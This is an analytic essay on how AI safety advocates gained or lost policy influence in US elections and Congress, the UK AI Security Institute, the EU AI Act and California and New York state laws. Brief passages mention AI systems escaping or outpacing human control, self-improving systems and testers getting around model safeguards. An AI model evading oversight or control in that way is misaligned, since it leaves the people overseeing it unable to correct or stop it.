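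NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the whole campaign. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided when the article appeared. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. An independent tracker found only $79 million of AI spending, but it covered just House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also backed the winning candidate for governor of Florida. The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a donor who mainly backs favorites in safe seats will nearly always pick winners.

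A network can also back a winning candidate and still not get the policies it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Both cases fit *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which reported a weak link between money and policy. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

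Public First can't claim much credit for the result either. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in a national swing that also defeated several Republicans Public First had supported. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, although voters may say that about many issues a pollster names. Some were surely thinking of electricity bills rather than escaped AI agents. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money, as Culpepper's work on salience would predict.

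Public First's clearest gain may be two new members of the House, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Both had written state AI laws, and as members they can introduce their ideas in Congress themselves.

### Bills in the old Congress and the new one

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows how early proposals can return under other sponsors. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden executive order that Trump revoked. This is weak evidence that the order's influence lasted, since 10^26 is a round number and California's law uses it too. But a Republican did sponsor a bill built around that threshold.

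As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election Trahan, its Democratic co-author, began rewriting it. Her outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she wants to require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

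The single, light national standard that investors wanted therefore looked less likely in December than in January. The administration had pursued it through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. None of these was a law, and the incoming House majority wants something different.

That majority cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats agree, they must win over at least four Republicans. Trump can then veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Leading the Future can therefore lose many races and still block a bill, as long as it keeps enough allies. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt made much the same point when he advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*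 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

Some older political access may become useful again in January, when Chuck Schumer will again lead the Senate majority. His allies had philanthropically funded fellows in their offices when they worked on AI legislation in 2023. Anyone from that period who kept in touch with his staff is better placed than a year ago, which supports the idea that a change of government interrupts some relationships without ending them. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to call its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. AI safety advocates who want to be among those contacts should probably introduce themselves now.

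### Nvidia and the president

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's access to Trump had been the most profitable in the industry. After he lobbied for months, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales to China of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, although none had shipped by then.

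In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of a major Nvidia customer, who was close to Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump and Vice-President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, which they did 11 days later. This was exceptional political access, but it made matters worse for Nvidia in Congress.

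Members of both parties moved to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding some restrictions. A year earlier, Congress had dropped a chip measure from that year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. By the start of December the company was looking for Democratic lobbyists, and Huang was due to testify before committees of both chambers.

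## Britain, the European Union and the American states

Most of what the Washington network built before 2025 depended on the president's goodwill. Elsewhere, people with early access used it to found an agency in Britain, help write a law in Brussels, and work on bills with individual legislators in the American states.

### How Britain built its institute

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth to chair a new taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* two months earlier that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he had an initial £100 million and the same delegated authority as the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

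He spent the summer hiring. Computer Weekly quotes the taskforce's claim that after 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, about ten times what the government had before. If so, the government had started with perhaps one or two experienced people. The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, and three organizations that study the dangers of advanced AI: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Philanthropists had supported such work when few governments were interested, so the 
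researchers' expertise is a good example of the assets Dafoe had in mind. But the researchers were useful for their skills, and many of them had probably never briefed a minister.

The leading developers also promised the taskforce "deep model access", according to its first progress report, quoted in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's research would inform future regulation.

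The institute's founders had gained their access in different ways. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led its creation. He had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and run digital campaigning for Vote Leave (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Like Jay Clayton in Washington, he had earned politicians' trust on other subjects. Jade Leung's background was in AI. She had helped start Dafoe's research centre at Oxford and then led governance work at OpenAI before joining the British government in October 2023.

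### Two changes of prime minister

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. That December, Leicht called Britain an exception because he thought AI safety policy was in trouble almost everywhere else. Labour also kept many of the people involved. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the 2023 summit, wrote the new government's plan for using AI to raise growth. In August 2025 Keir Starmer made Leung, by then the institute's chief technology officer, his AI adviser. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became interim head of AI policy in the department that houses it, according to Transformer's *Exclusive: UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

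The institute's remit changed more than its staff did. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech and gave it a new criminal misuse team. The interim director who replaced Ilott came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Civil rights groups had more reason to complain than AI safety advocates did. As with CAISI, the safety advocates lost little, because the institute still tested models for dangerous capabilities and studied loss of control.

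Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. A month later, the AI Security Institute named de Zoete as its director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). The institute lists Hogarth as its chair, Leung as vice-chair, and Nate Burnikell, who has worked there from the start, as chief strategy officer.

Four of these six people held senior posts at the institute three years after its founding, under a different party and the third prime minister since, though the sample favours people who stayed prominent. In Washington, by contrast, every political appointee in Matheny's network had gone by January 2025. Most jobs at the institute belong to the civil service, which helped people stay. De Zoete left with Sunak but returned under Labour despite his Conservative past. Clifford instead took a global lobbying job, and a House of Commons committee wrote to ministers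 to express concern about it.

### Testing without legal powers

By April 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. They add that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model.

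In January 2026 an MP asked what ministers could do if the institute found that an unreleased model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that Britain regulates AI at the point of use and pointed to existing laws for each sector (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In a later Lords debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable 5, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister in that debate confirmed only that the tests had taken place. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before release, but the British government could not have required it to.

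In September the institute nearly lost its early access to American models. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, an updated model. On 12 October Narayan announced that talks with Washington had secured access again. When asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

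The episode supports the view that leverage belongs to whoever controls the technology or can give orders to those who do. But Britain regained its access, and Narayan credited meetings between ministers and technology executives, which suggests that relationships still had some influence. He had an interest in crediting those meetings, since he had reportedly lobbied for the change himself.

The institute's best claim to influence came a few weeks later. Burnham had regarded AI as "largely peripheral" when he took office, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 30 November, citing a letter from the institute, he told a committee of MPs that the world was close to a dangerous tipping point. The institute's staff believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control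 it. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

Burnham's warning was partly a response to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which apparently used AI and forced some services offline. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Without the institute, he would probably still have said something about AI and cyberattacks, but he would have been less likely to talk about systems that improve themselves without human direction, which had nothing to do with the attack. The early investment in the institute seems to have changed how the prime minister understood the crisis.

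### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The first plan was a short bill requiring those companies to submit their models to the institute for testing, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. Ministers then decided on a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which tied the safety rules to a dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. Press reports at the time also attributed the delay to a wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

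In May 2026 the government announced 37 bills for the new session, none of them an AI bill. One would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could try out new AI products (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*). In October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and might use a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to require reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Burnham's announcements in November did not include a frontier AI bill either, though his government had found another £500 million for testing and cyber defences.

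By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians supported the call for regulation from ControlAI, an advocacy group whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. But these parliamentarians can do little while the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable.

The institute may also have made the bill easier to postpone. While companies cooperate voluntarily, a law seems to add little, and it might annoy both the companies and the American government. That argument weakened when the American government interrupted the institute's access, though a British law could not have forced it to restore that access and could only have kept untested models off the British market.

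The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to inspect a model or stop its release. The committee wants a bill in the next session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) would make the institute the regulator instead. Leicht's warning about institutes that have to enforce controversial rules supports the committee's proposal. Companies might also be less willing to show their models to an institute that could fine them.

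### From an expert group to the AI Act

The European Union started earlier, in June 2018, when the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, including academics, company representatives and Jaan Tallinn. The following year the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that industry had got the group to drop its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

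The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act turned several of the seven requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It also banned a few practices outright, so Metzinger's idea of bans had more success there than in the group. The proposal barely covered general-purpose models, because it classified systems by their use and a general-purpose model has no particular use.

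The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, argued in 2021 that this was a mistake. It said that without duties on the developers of large models, the smaller companies that built products on them would be responsible for flaws they could not fix. National governments first considered excluding such models, but by December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, they had agreed to cover them and leave the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for direct duties on developers, in a text negotiated by Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache.

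Kingdon's theory fits this well, since advocates had spent more than a year building acceptance for an idea before the public had reason to care about it. These advocates had far less access than their opponents. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. OpenAI had also lobbied in 2022 against treating its general-purpose models as high-risk.

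### Mistral and the last month of negotiations

In November 2023, when a final text was close, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France was protecting Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been the French minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He held shares in the company, said publicly that the law could kill it, and sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. His access had outlasted his time in office, but Emmanuel Macron, the president he had served, was still in power, so the case is a weaker exception to the lobbying research than it seems.

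The Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules, and Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, said publicly that Mistral was not defending the general interest. The December 2023 deal was a compromise. Developers of all general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. The extra duties would apply only to models above the computation threshold. Companies could use a code of practice to show that they complied, so the binding law kept part of the Franco-German-Italian proposal.

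The advocates lost some of their independence in doing this, because they had to help save the whole Act to save the rules they cared about. Leicht thought this alliance, among others, had damaged their reputation. He also thought the fight had left the French government determined to obstruct safety policy.

### The Code of Practice and the Omnibus

The law left most of the detail to the Code of Practice, which led to a second round of lobbying. Charbel-Raphael says the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, at first planned to draft the code with industry alone. He says someone persuaded it to include civil society, but not who. About 1,000 people took part, and independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting.

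The final code of July 2025 names four risks that developers of the largest models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control had been a fringe concern when the expert group met in 2018. Civil rights groups had less success, since the code treats risks to fundamental rights as something for developers to consider, not something they must always assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

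That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission kept to its date for general-purpose models, whose developers have had to comply since August 2025. In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, restrict a model or impose fines.

Industry had more success with the Digital Omnibus, a law amending several EU digital rules, which took effect in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The rules that advocates added after the Commission's first draft are therefore in force before most of the high-risk rules that the draft contained. The high-risk rules may have been postponed partly because they affect thousands of companies, many of them European, while the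 strictest rules on general-purpose models affect a handful, mostly American.

Tudorache left the Parliament in 2024, but Benifei stayed and helped monitor how the Commission applied the Act. Others now enforce it. Charbel-Raphael thinks enforcement depends on how well the AI Office does its job and on whether the responsible commissioner is willing to issue fines during a geopolitical crisis. He also notes that the Act did not apply to Mythos in spring 2026 because Anthropic had not yet put the model on the European market.

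### California's second attempt

In American states, a bill needs a legislator to sponsor it, and advocates found an unusually persistent sponsor in Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. His first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to test them, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size rather than on how people used them.

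Newsom then asked three experts to advise him on what to do instead. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, and another was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic hired in 2026. The three experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Two of the three groups that had formally backed SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also backed SB 53. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

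After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Leicht predicted that the bill's opponents would be more effective next time. They did not stop SB 53, but by then Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The governor, who could veto the new bill too, had already decided how much he would accept. Charbel-Raphael, who says he has no experience of American politics, cites Wiener as a case where reaching one effective legislator was transformative.

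SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, along with two other California laws introduced by different legislators. One requires developers to describe their training data, and the other requires companies to protect users of companion chatbots, especially children. Parents and child-safety groups had campaigned for the chatbot law. By then AI safety advocates were one of several groups with allies in the state government.

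### New York and Illinois

In New York, Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate sponsored the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* calls the final text "severely weakened", apparently at the request of the investors who were by then paying for advertisements against Bores's congressional campaign.

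| Bill | Ban on releasing very risky models? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of computation for training; more for repeat violations | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before it took effect |
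| RAISE Act as signed | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Bores kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and the final law also created an office to oversee developers. He pointed out that Hochul signed an AI safety bill after Trump had threatened to punish states for passing them. That is a fair defence, but the companies got most of what they wanted in the last few weeks, when only the governor's office and a few negotiators had a say. Advocates had spent a year winning over legislators, most of whom had no say at that stage.

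Illinois, where neither Wiener nor Bores is a legislator, took up the subject in SB 315, so the idea no longer depends on its first sponsors. That will matter in January, when Wiener moves to Congress and California's law loses its main defender in Sacramento.

### Elections, industry pressure and neglect

UK AISI survived a change of governing party even though no statute protected it. It was cheap and useful, and neither main party wanted to close it, but a hostile prime minister could still do so quickly. The EU's AI Act is much harder to remove, because the Commission has to propose a change and both the Parliament and a large majority of member governments have to accept it. The US president cannot override the state laws alone, but Congress could override all of them by passing one bill that the president signs.

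The institute has almost no protection against industry pressure, since companies can refuse to cooperate with it. The AI Act gives European officials more bargaining power. Under the Act, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined 3 per cent, or $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A fine that size would matter to any company, but the AI Office may never impose one. In all three places, industry did best when a few people were settling details, as Culpepper would expect. This happened in the last month of talks in Brussels, in the governor's office in Albany, and in the years when British ministers were deciding what their bill should cover.

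The institute is the least affected by political neglect. Its staff kept testing models while Starmer's bill stalled and while Burnham was focused on other things, and they had a letter ready when he started to pay attention. A law achieves much less if nobody enforces it. Enforcement depends on California's attorney general deciding to sue and the AI Office deciding to investigate, and both have other work.

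The London adviser's 2021 contacts would have been most useful in the summer of 2023, when Hogarth was hiring and a civil servant could have passed on the names of people who knew how to test a model. By 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and direct access to the prime minister, so officials had less need to call her about the risks. The government still had no bill, and she had probably never met the ministers who were deciding whether to write one.
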